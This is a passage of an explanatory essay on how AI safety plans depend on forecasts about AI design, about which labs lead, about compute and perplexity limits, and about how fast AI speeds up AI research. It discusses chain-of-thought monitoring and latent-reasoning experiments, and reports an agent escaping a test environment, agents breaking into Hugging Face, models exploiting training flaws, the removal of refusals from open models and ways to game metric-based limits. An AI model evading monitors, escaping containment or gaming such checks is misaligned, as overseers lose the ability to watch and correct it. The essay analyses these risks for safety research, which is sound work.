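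In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that alignment research should focus most on "prosaic" AI, meaning a machine that can do what people do, built with existing methods and no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and higher if powerful AI came soon, which is also when he thought alignment work would matter most. He guessed that an hour of this work would matter about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it would if AI arrived later.

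Christiano also calculated how much it would help to know the design in advance. Suppose the most likely design has probability p, and work on one design is useless for every other. A researcher who bets on that design is right with probability p, so knowing the design would make the work at most 1 ÷ p times as valuable, or four times if p is 25%. Not knowing the design is therefore a large loss, but it is not a reason to wait. The calculation assumes that researchers can list the possible designs, since nobody can work on one that nobody has imagined.

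Some MIRI researchers objected that prosaic AI was probably impossible to align. Christiano answered that they had no rigorous argument for this. He added that if the researchers were right, people urgently needed to know, because they would then have to agree on limits to what anyone built.

### How the two agendas fared

Companies built their leading systems from neural networks and ever more computation, as Christiano had thought plausible. He was less accurate about how they would be trained. He expected reinforcement learning to be the most likely route to superhuman prosaic AI, and his example of the danger was a system that runs a business to maximise profit, but LLMs learned from human writing first.

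People inside the leading companies misjudged the design too. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI, recalls that senior DeepMind researchers expected AI to need some kind of body, usually in a simulated world. They paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT language models.

One safety method still worked after the design of AI systems changed. Christiano and his colleagues first used human judgements to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model with more than 100 times as many connections.

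Ngo argued in 2026 that Christiano's forecast had come true but his research strategy had gone wrong. In Ngo's view, Christiano thought that only people who wanted to build AI from first principles needed a theory of intelligence, when researchers could also use one to align neural networks that companies had built without it. Ngo adds that alignment researchers sped up AI considerably, partly because training on human judgements helped make ChatGPT easy to use. He now favours research like MIRI's, because good scientific theories often hold far beyond the cases their discoverers studied.

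His critics disagreed about how much such theory could achieve. Some doubted that intelligence follows laws as simple as those of physics. One early contributor to the mathematics said he saw little connection between it and the AI that companies are now developing. Another critic observed that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics, which suggests that a theory of intelligence might also have to come after the machines. Others replied that James Watt had relied on earlier research into heat. A successful theory would probably transfer better than any other safety work, but this research has not yet produced a method companies can apply to their models.

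### Google DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

Google DeepMind made much the same bet as Christiano in April 2025, when its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumed that the current paradigm would continue. Much of the plan follows from this assumption. The paradigm relies on learning and search, which both need a signal that distinguishes good actions from bad ones, so developers must be able to judge a system's actions even when it is more capable than they are. The plan proposes amplified oversight, in which AI helps people make these judgements. But the judgements are resource-intensive and cover only situations that come up in training, so developers also need to train systems on unusual cases and run lightweight monitors that send the most suspicious outputs for full review. These methods would matter much less for a system that hardly learned at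 all.

Google DeepMind considers two ways in which the assumption could fail. The first is that progress within the paradigm stalls. Against this, the plan makes three claims:

- Past gains came mainly from more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms.
- All three could plausibly keep growing at recent rates until 2030.
- Further growth should make AI more capable.

It bases the second claim on a study of electricity, chip supply, data and delays within the hardware. The study found that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, which is nearly seven years of growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year.

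The assumption could also fail because a new paradigm takes over. Here the plan has three more claims:

- A rival would start far behind in money and expertise.
- Steady progress gives companies less reason to invest in rivals.
- No mature alternative shows nearly as much promise.

The first two are a form of the lock-in argument. The plan also gives a reason to doubt them: a cheaper alternative becomes more attractive as the cost of leading systems rises. Investors turned to thin-film solar cells for this reason when polysilicon was expensive, though silicon kept its lead.

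If progress stalled, much of the research would become irrelevant, but so would many of the dangers it addresses. Google DeepMind concedes that if a new paradigm took over instead, many of its plans would "no longer be appropriate" and it would have to rethink its approach from the start.

Only a drastic change would break the assumption. The plan's two examples are computer copies of human brains and programs that make little use of learning. But a smaller change could still defeat a particular safety method. For example, a network that reasons without writing anything down still learns from data and uses vast computation, so the assumption would hold, but monitoring written reasoning would not work on it.

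Google DeepMind's later study of AI beyond human level uses a narrower definition that separates true paradigm shifts from evolutions of the paradigm. Genewein and colleagues use "evolutions" to mean improvements that many researchers are already pursuing with leading models, such as nearly unlimited memory and the ability to keep learning after release. A shift would be something like a completely new architecture (the way a network's parts connect) or a new training procedure. They think shifts will probably come when the current approach stops improving. Forecasters can't predict a shift simply by extending the list of projects already under way, because the idea behind it may not exist yet.

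Even a gradual change in how AI systems are built can undermine a safety method. For example, developers now usually finish training a model before they release it, so the model they tested is the one people use. If the model kept learning after release, its test results would gradually go out of date.

Genewein and colleagues recommend more paradigm-independent theory about superintelligence and its limits to reduce uncertainty about paradigm shifts. This is close to MIRI's reason for studying idealised agents.

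### Behaviour, internals and written reasoning

Safety methods differ in how much knowledge of the system they require, and behavioural tests require the least. A tester gives the system a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and records the result. This works for any system that can accept the task and respond.

Interpretability methods examine a network's internals. As an LLM processes text, its units produce large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses the activations to detect, for example, whether the model is relying on a certain piece of information. They can also split the activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and work out what each one responds to.

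These methods need access to the network, and researchers have to fit the probes and components to each new model. The general approach may still work on other kinds of network, because a system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, so its activity may split into parts that people can study separately. Networks that learn about the same world may also form similar concepts, though researchers cannot count on this for a design that does not exist yet.

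Safety methods that rely on reading a system's written reasoning depend most on its design. They work only if the system reasons in words, people or other programs can understand those words, and the words help determine what the system does.

| Method | What it needs | If the system reasons without words | If the system is not a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | A way to set tasks and see the results | Still works | Still works, but the results may mean something different |
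| Reading internals | Access to the activations and a way to link them to behaviour | Can work, with new probes | Needs new tools |
| Reading written reasoning | Readable reasoning that the system actually uses | Has nothing to read directly | Works only if the system also reasons in words |

Developers have to consider more than how well a method transfers. A test of behaviour shows what a system did in the situations the testers tried. Methods that depend more on the system's design can also give some idea of why it behaved that way, which helps in judging what it might do elsewhere.

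### Monitoring the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example of a useful safety method that depends on how an AI system is built. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the system's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. Developers can then block the system's action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations give two reasons why a model's written reasoning may be informative. On hard tasks, models need to write down their reasoning to succeed. On easier tasks they often do so anyway, although this is less dependable.

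The first reason is the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading models. For each word (or piece of a word) it writes, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers. Information from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text the model has already written. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, much as a person doing a long sum has to write down intermediate results.

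This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, but models tend to use words in their ordinary sense because they first learned from human writing. The method thus relies on features of current AI, the transformer and pretraining on text, and a change to either could weaken it.

Monitoring models' written reasoning has already helped in practice. When models exploited a flaw in their training task or followed malicious instructions on a website, their reasoning often made this explicit. Researchers have also read the reasoning to find faulty tests, including some in which a software bug caused the model to fail. But the written reasoning can be incomplete, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

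Korbak and colleagues call the method fragile and describe four developments that could weaken it:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Earlier training relied mostly on text that people had written or judged, which favoured readable language. Rewards for correct answers alone give a model no reason to stay readable.
- **Direct training of the reasoning.** Developers may reward reasoning that is shorter or follows a certain style. The text may then reflect less accurately how the model reached its answer. This kind of training could also make models reason more safely, so the paper does not rule it out.
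- **Indirect pressure.** Developers train final answers to please people. The same network writes the reasoning, so this training can change the reasoning too.
- **New architectures.** Some experimental models use latent reasoning, in which intermediate steps stay as internal numbers and never become words.

Of the four changes that could affect whether people can read a model's reasoning, only the last involves a new architecture. The other three could happen in the transformers companies already use, as side effects of ordinary training decisions. So a forecaster who correctly predicted that LLMs would remain dominant could still be wrong about whether people could read their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well monitors work on each model, publish the results and take them into account when they choose how to train and release models.

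### An experiment with latent reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) tested how much worse monitors perform when the reasoning becomes latent. Models answered school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with and without a hint in which the user suggested the right answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to detect whether the model had relied on it.

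The researchers compared models that wrote out their reasoning, two kinds of latent-reasoning model (CODI and SIM-CoT), and models that answered without intermediate steps. Some of the original models hardly used the hints, so the researchers first trained all the models to use them.

Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen case of reliance higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows approximate average scores for probes that read a model's activations as it gave its answer. Familiar questions come from the same collection as the training questions, and unfamiliar ones come from a different collection.

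| How the model reasoned | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, unfamiliar | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On familiar questions, probes detected reliance about as well in latent-reasoning models as in models that reasoned in writing, and CODI was even easier to monitor on everyday questions. But on unfamiliar everyday questions, probe scores fell sharply for both latent models, and for SIM-CoT the probe did little better than guessing.

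Written reasoning helped most in mathematics because a monitor could spot contradictions between the model's final answer and the last step of its working. These appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it did not. On everyday questions, the model could usually write a plausible case for the suggested answer. The equivalent mismatch appeared in only 26% of cases with reliance and 7% of those without, so reading the reasoning gave little advantage.

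Ferreira and colleagues also translated the latent steps into rough text. Monitors trained on this text did about as well in mathematics as monitors that read real written reasoning, but the translations were mostly unreadable for everyday questions.

The experiment is good evidence that latent reasoning does not make monitoring impossible. It is weaker evidence about leading models, because all the tested models came from one small LLM with about a billion connections. The written reasoning in the mathematics tests was also just a few short equations, while Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned with tasks that need long reasoning.

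The researchers also had labelled examples of the behaviour they were training the probes to detect, and developers may not have such examples. Someone who reads written reasoning can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for, but a probe for hints detects only reliance on hints. If companies move to latent reasoning, probes could replace part of what monitors now do, but developers would first need to know which behaviours to train them on.

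### How much LLM research would transfer

Some alignment researchers argue that much LLM research would still be valuable even if the most powerful future systems are not LLMs in today's sense. Those systems might gain most of their ability from a growing store of memories, combine a neural network with hand-written logic, or learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world.

Some safety research could be used directly on AI systems that are not transformers. Testers could run many of the same behavioural tests, including those for dangerous abilities. Researchers could also repeat experiments such as training a model to have a hidden goal and asking other researchers to find it, or letting a model learn to cheat on programming tasks and checking whether it then misbehaves elsewhere. Neither experiment requires a transformer, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work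 of adapting them. Even if the original results did not hold for the new system, researchers would already know which questions to ask.

Second, LLMs will probably help to build, test and monitor their successors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety. If so, research that makes LLMs more honest would help even if LLMs were later replaced, because an LLM that falsely reported solving a safety problem could leave its successor with a serious flaw. But a more reliable LLM would also help companies build that successor sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it.

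Transfer reduces the cost of betting on the wrong design. In Christiano's calculation, work on one design was useless for all the others. If it instead keeps a share s of its value, knowing the design in advance makes the work at most this many times as valuable:

1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) × s)

With p at 25% and s at 50%, the limit falls from 4 to 1.6. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured s for a paradigm change.

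The main counterargument is that other systems may apply what they learned in training to new situations differently from LLMs. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in LLMs might not predict another system's behaviour at all. Testers could still run it and get a score, but they might not realise that the score was meaningless.

Experiments have a similar problem. Researchers often train a flaw into a model so that they can study it. This is useful only if the artificial flaw resembles flaws that arise by accident, and the resemblance could be weaker in a different kind of system. Researchers would therefore have to recheck their tests for each new design, for example by comparing test scores with how the systems behave over long periods of real use. The value of s may depend more on how quickly they could recheck the tests than on how much of the software they could reuse.

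### Steven Byrnes and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects much less LLM research to transfer. He thinks LLMs will stop short of the most powerful AI and that a different paradigm will overtake them. He calls systems built on that paradigm "brain-like" because they would use learning methods similar to the human brain's, though they would not need to copy any particular person's brain.

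Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives such as hunger, pain and the desire for company. It roughly corresponds to the reward function in reinforcement learning, which determines what is rewarded.

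Byrnes bases his case for a new paradigm on the fact that people developed language, science and industry without anyone to copy, while LLMs acquired much of their ability by imitating human writing. He infers that the brain's way of learning can do something that LLMs cannot. He expects researchers to discover how it works eventually, and thinks it may be fairly simple and need far less computation than today's leading systems.

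This would change the alignment problem. In Byrnes's view, LLMs often behave in recognisably human ways because they learned from human text. A brain-like system would learn mainly from its own experience and rewards, so it would not acquire decent habits by imitation. He expects such a system to pursue its goals ruthlessly if it has the kinds of reward function researchers normally use. He therefore studies how the Steering Subsystem produces compassion and other social feelings, hoping that developers could build something similar into an AI.

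If he is right, researchers could still run many behavioural tests, but years of results from LLMs would be of little use for predicting how a brain-like system would act. Monitors could not rely on written reasoning either, since such a system might do most of its thinking without words.

Recent evidence on Byrnes's view is mixed. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 count against the idea that systems trained first to imitate people cannot go far beyond what people already know. But developers of leading models have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is central to Byrnes's design. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods lack something needed for human-level AI, such as the ability to keep learning. They expect researchers to add what is missing to the current paradigm, while Byrnes expects a new paradigm.

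His own research also depends on which path AI development takes. If companies build AI far beyond human ability by improving LLMs, knowing how the hypothalamus produces compassion may have little direct use. A better understanding of which rewards lead to good motives would be more useful in that case, because developers already use rewards to train LLMs.

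## Safety plans that depend on which companies lead and which rules fit

Even if Byrnes works out how to build compassion into a brain-like AI, his research will help only if the company that builds such a system uses it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on who builds it, including whether those people will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

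Some safety methods, such as reading a model's activations, require access to the model itself, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let outsiders download their leading models. Outsiders can study open-weight models, which anyone may download, but many of the most worrying behaviours do not appear in small models. If a company develops a safety method and does not share it, the method will not help once a rival takes the lead.

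A company's promises also bind only that company. Anthropic pioneered policies under which a developer stops scaling up its models if tests find dangers it cannot yet handle. Most of its rivals adopted weaker versions, and Anthropic later loosened its own. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the pause as having "a real competitive cost".

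Other plans work only if the right company is well ahead of its rivals. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A company that is one month ahead and pauses for six months ends up five months behind, unless its rivals pause too.

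Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. They disagree partly about China's position, but mostly about how long the safety work will take.

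### Forecasts of who would lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that forecast AI progress and its effect on world politics. Two of its eight main predictions concern the years after 2027 and are too early to grade. The other six stood as follows in mid-2026.

| Prediction | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
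| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Yearly investment heads towards a trillion dollars | Ahead of the forecast |
| Open models fade, and secret methods give the United States a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Undecided |
| The US government starts a formal project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028 | Undecided |

Two of the three successful predictions concern aggregate trends, and the one clear failure concerns which organisations would have capable AI. That failure also matters most to the essay's advice. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their models and methods as state secrets so that rival countries could not get them. But by mid-2026 the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind the best proprietary models. If anyone can download a similar model a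 few months later, secrecy gives a government only a temporary advantage.

Some readers consider "wrong" too harsh, because the best models are still proprietary and investors are paying heavily for that lead. The forecast does look better if it is judged only on who has the best models. But Aschenbrenner's policy relied on the gap between proprietary and open models lasting. If open models fell, say, 18 months behind and stayed there, it would be fair to reconsider whether the forecast was wrong.

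The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a larger set of forecasts. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades those from the previous edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It found that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 edition marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

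They also describe some failures as "the right trend and the wrong protagonist", most clearly a forecast about Apple and AI that runs on the user's own device. Giving half a point to predictions whose expected trend came about through a different organisation raises the report's score from 48% to 57%. Half a point is generous for a safety team's purposes, because the team may have spent a year building a relationship with the wrong company.

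Some forecasts about organisations did well. Those about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, counting half points, compared with 38% each for geopolitics and investment. The last two groups contain only four forecasts each, so one different result would change their scores a lot. One of the best predictions, listed in the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, was that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months. The prediction did not specify which company would build the model.

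### How close the leaders are

The company with the best model has often changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it with 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead 16 days later, on 16 April, when o3 scored 147.1. The ranking of Gemini and o3 was uncertain because their 90% ranges overlapped, running from 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini and from 145.3 to 148.5 for o3.

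Anthropic and OpenAI were still close in November 2026, as their ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, and CA23 estimated then that the lead was under a month. In August, the *AI 2027* team had estimated a longer lead over China, of about six months.

Gaps of this size can limit how long a safety measure works, even if every leading American company adopts it. Suppose they all train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks. If open-weight models reach the same ability three to six months later, an attacker can download one and train the refusals away. Defenders can use those months to repair vulnerable software, but they cannot count on the refusals after that.

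### Bets on OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected to do more good by influencing the organisation than by paying for its research.

A bet like this succeeds only if the organisation becomes important and the funder still has influence when it does. If, for illustration, the first part has a 40% chance and the second then has a 30% chance, the whole bet has a 12% chance. Open Philanthropy did much better on the first part than on the second. OpenAI became a leading company. It also set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and a group of its researchers left after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky left the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within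 days and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Nobody can say how OpenAI would have behaved without the grant.

Many people who worried about AI safety then supported Anthropic as employees, advisers or investors. One safety researcher's impression was that Anthropic employed the largest share of the field's talent, weighted by skill, in 2024, and more than half of it by early 2026. The researcher did not think this concentration was clearly bad, since a company with more talent and money is better able to use safer methods that slow it down. But if Anthropic's leaders are wrong about an important question, or if profit distorts their judgement, the mistake now affects much of the field.

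Others called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many safety organisations outside Anthropic, particularly in policy and forecasting. Their objection was weaker for technical research, where outsiders often lack access to the models that show the behaviour they want to study, and companies publish some results late or never.

Supporters of Anthropic also argue that it influences its rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. CA23, who criticizes Anthropic's strategy overall, agrees that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

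Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks even Anthropic's own standards are far too low. He argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic also encourages others to build more powerful AI sooner. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. If so, who leads matters less for safety practices that spread through imitation than for a plan in which the leader pauses and uses up its lead.

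### Laws that count training computation

A law can bind every developer it covers, so its effect should depend less on which company is ahead. But lawmakers have to define which models the law covers, and that definition can depend on how companies build AI.

Several governments have used training computation to decide which AI models their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has extra duties to test the model and reduce serious risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts.

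Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules largely assumed companies would make AI more capable by scaling up pretraining. Companies were already turning to reasoning models, which use more computation each time they answer.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Training takes about six operations per connection for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A network with 100 billion connections and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

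6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

This training total is below the European threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per connection for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model reasons for a million tokens first, the answer needs about a thousand times as much computation and may be much better. The law treats the model the same way in both cases because the training total is the same.

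More efficient training weakens the thresholds too. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, then matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below both thresholds.

Anthropic has confirmed that this is a practical problem. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss highly capable models. He added that, because of this threshold, regulation did not cover the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

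Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency triples each year, this tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up research.

The disclosure is a problem for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that one such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a leading model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train one. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

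Total computation has kept growing much as forecasters expected, but the thresholds became less useful because developers found ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation and moved some computation from training models to running them.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that does take more efficient training into account. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies track how well their models predict text after pretraining. The usual measure is:

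log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability given to each correct token)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and a lower value is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, commented on OpenAI's chart of past models that "not one soul upon the Earth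 predicted which capabilities would fall where".

The trend has not been steady either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If regulators had set a limit 0.1 below the early 2026 level, OpenAI would have taken about four and a half years to reach it at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one. The change may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI tested its models on a small dataset.

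On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea of shared limits. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Companies would also need to measure perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −1,000 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens scores 0.77, while one that splits it into 1,700 scores 0.59. Only the second would be past a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this particular problem.

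Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a company that trains a model never to write the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but subtler versions could look like ordinary design choices, so Larsen and colleagues think auditors may have to read the training code and data.

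### How the limit could change what companies build

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper with McCandlish and others, and still considers loss an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

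One is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples, with scores from Anthropic's index of overall ability.

| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores, despite being released almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go beyond GPT-4's pretraining score, OpenAI could apparently still have built most of its models up to late 2025.

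Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. His remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

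If he is right, the limit could work against Pachocki's aim, which is for companies to wait until they have better ways to monitor AI. Korbak and colleagues list more reinforcement learning among the developments that could make a model's written reasoning harder to read, so a company could stay below the perplexity limit while its models became harder to monitor.

How far companies could get this way is uncertain. Reinforcement learning seems to help largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, which costs more each time someone uses the model. That expense could limit how much reinforcement learning can replace better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still find it plausible that later training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

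Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that a limit that leaves out later training is incomplete, but that companies could add further limits once they had agreed on the first. They are more worried that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods and store them up. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also expects companies to spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues would limit progress in pretraining methods as well.

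Kaplan would track loss but add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company could not get around these just by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But these measures rely on tests of finished models, and Pachocki expects future models to get better at recognising tests.

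## Safety plans that depend on how fast AI speeds up its own development

One measure Kaplan wants companies to track is how much AI speeds up AI research. This speedup also affects how long people would have to fix a safety problem. Forecasters often treat three questions as one: when AI will be able to do AI research, how fast progress will be after that, and whether that progress will come in jumps.

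A forecaster can answer each question separately. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expected in February 2026 that AI would take over programming at a leading company in 2029 and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people, about a year later. Lifland expected the first step in the early 2030s and the second about two years after that. Fast progress can also be smooth. A thousandfold improvement in one year could consist of ten doublings, with time to measure each one.

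### A simple model of the feedback

Software efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computation. If AI does the research that improves it, each improvement enlarges the research workforce, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. But improvements also become harder to find. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Then:

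time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, and the division by 2 accounts for a workforce twice as large. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, so it arrives in 71% of the time. If r is 0.75, it takes 2.52 times as much work and 26% longer. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

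The table assumes that the first doubling takes three and a half months and that computing power stays constant.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 22 months |
| 1 | The same | 35 months |
| 0.75 | 26% longer | 10 years |

Past data can fit both the top row and the bottom row. Suppose a company's total research and its computing power for experiments have both doubled every seven months, while software efficiency has doubled every three and a half months. Efficiency has therefore doubled twice in the time research and computing power each doubled once. One forecaster thinks the research caused both doublings of efficiency, so r is 2. Another thinks research caused only 0.75 of a doubling and computing power caused the rest, so r is 0.75.

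The two models match on every past measurement because research and computing power always grew together. Their forecasts differ only when AI multiplies the research work without multiplying the chips. In that case, the forecast for a thousandfold improvement is one year under one model and ten years under the other. Lafond and colleagues had a similar difficulty with solar costs, because cumulative production had risen along with time.

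Estimates of r are correspondingly wide. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a central figure of about 1.2 and a range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would accelerate at the central figure but fade almost at once at the low end of the range.

The model also cannot hold for long when r is well above 1. With r at 2, efficiency would become infinite after 12 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and expect physical and practical limits to turn it into an S-curve. They say nobody knows when those limits would start to matter for AI research. The ceiling on solar power is unknown in the same way.

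### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a larger workforce may not bring proportionally faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers would have to be for overall progress to double:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computation for training. If training computation grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
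2. Software progress depends on both research work and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments does not speed up, the gain in research work must be the square of the gain in software. That is between four and nine times.
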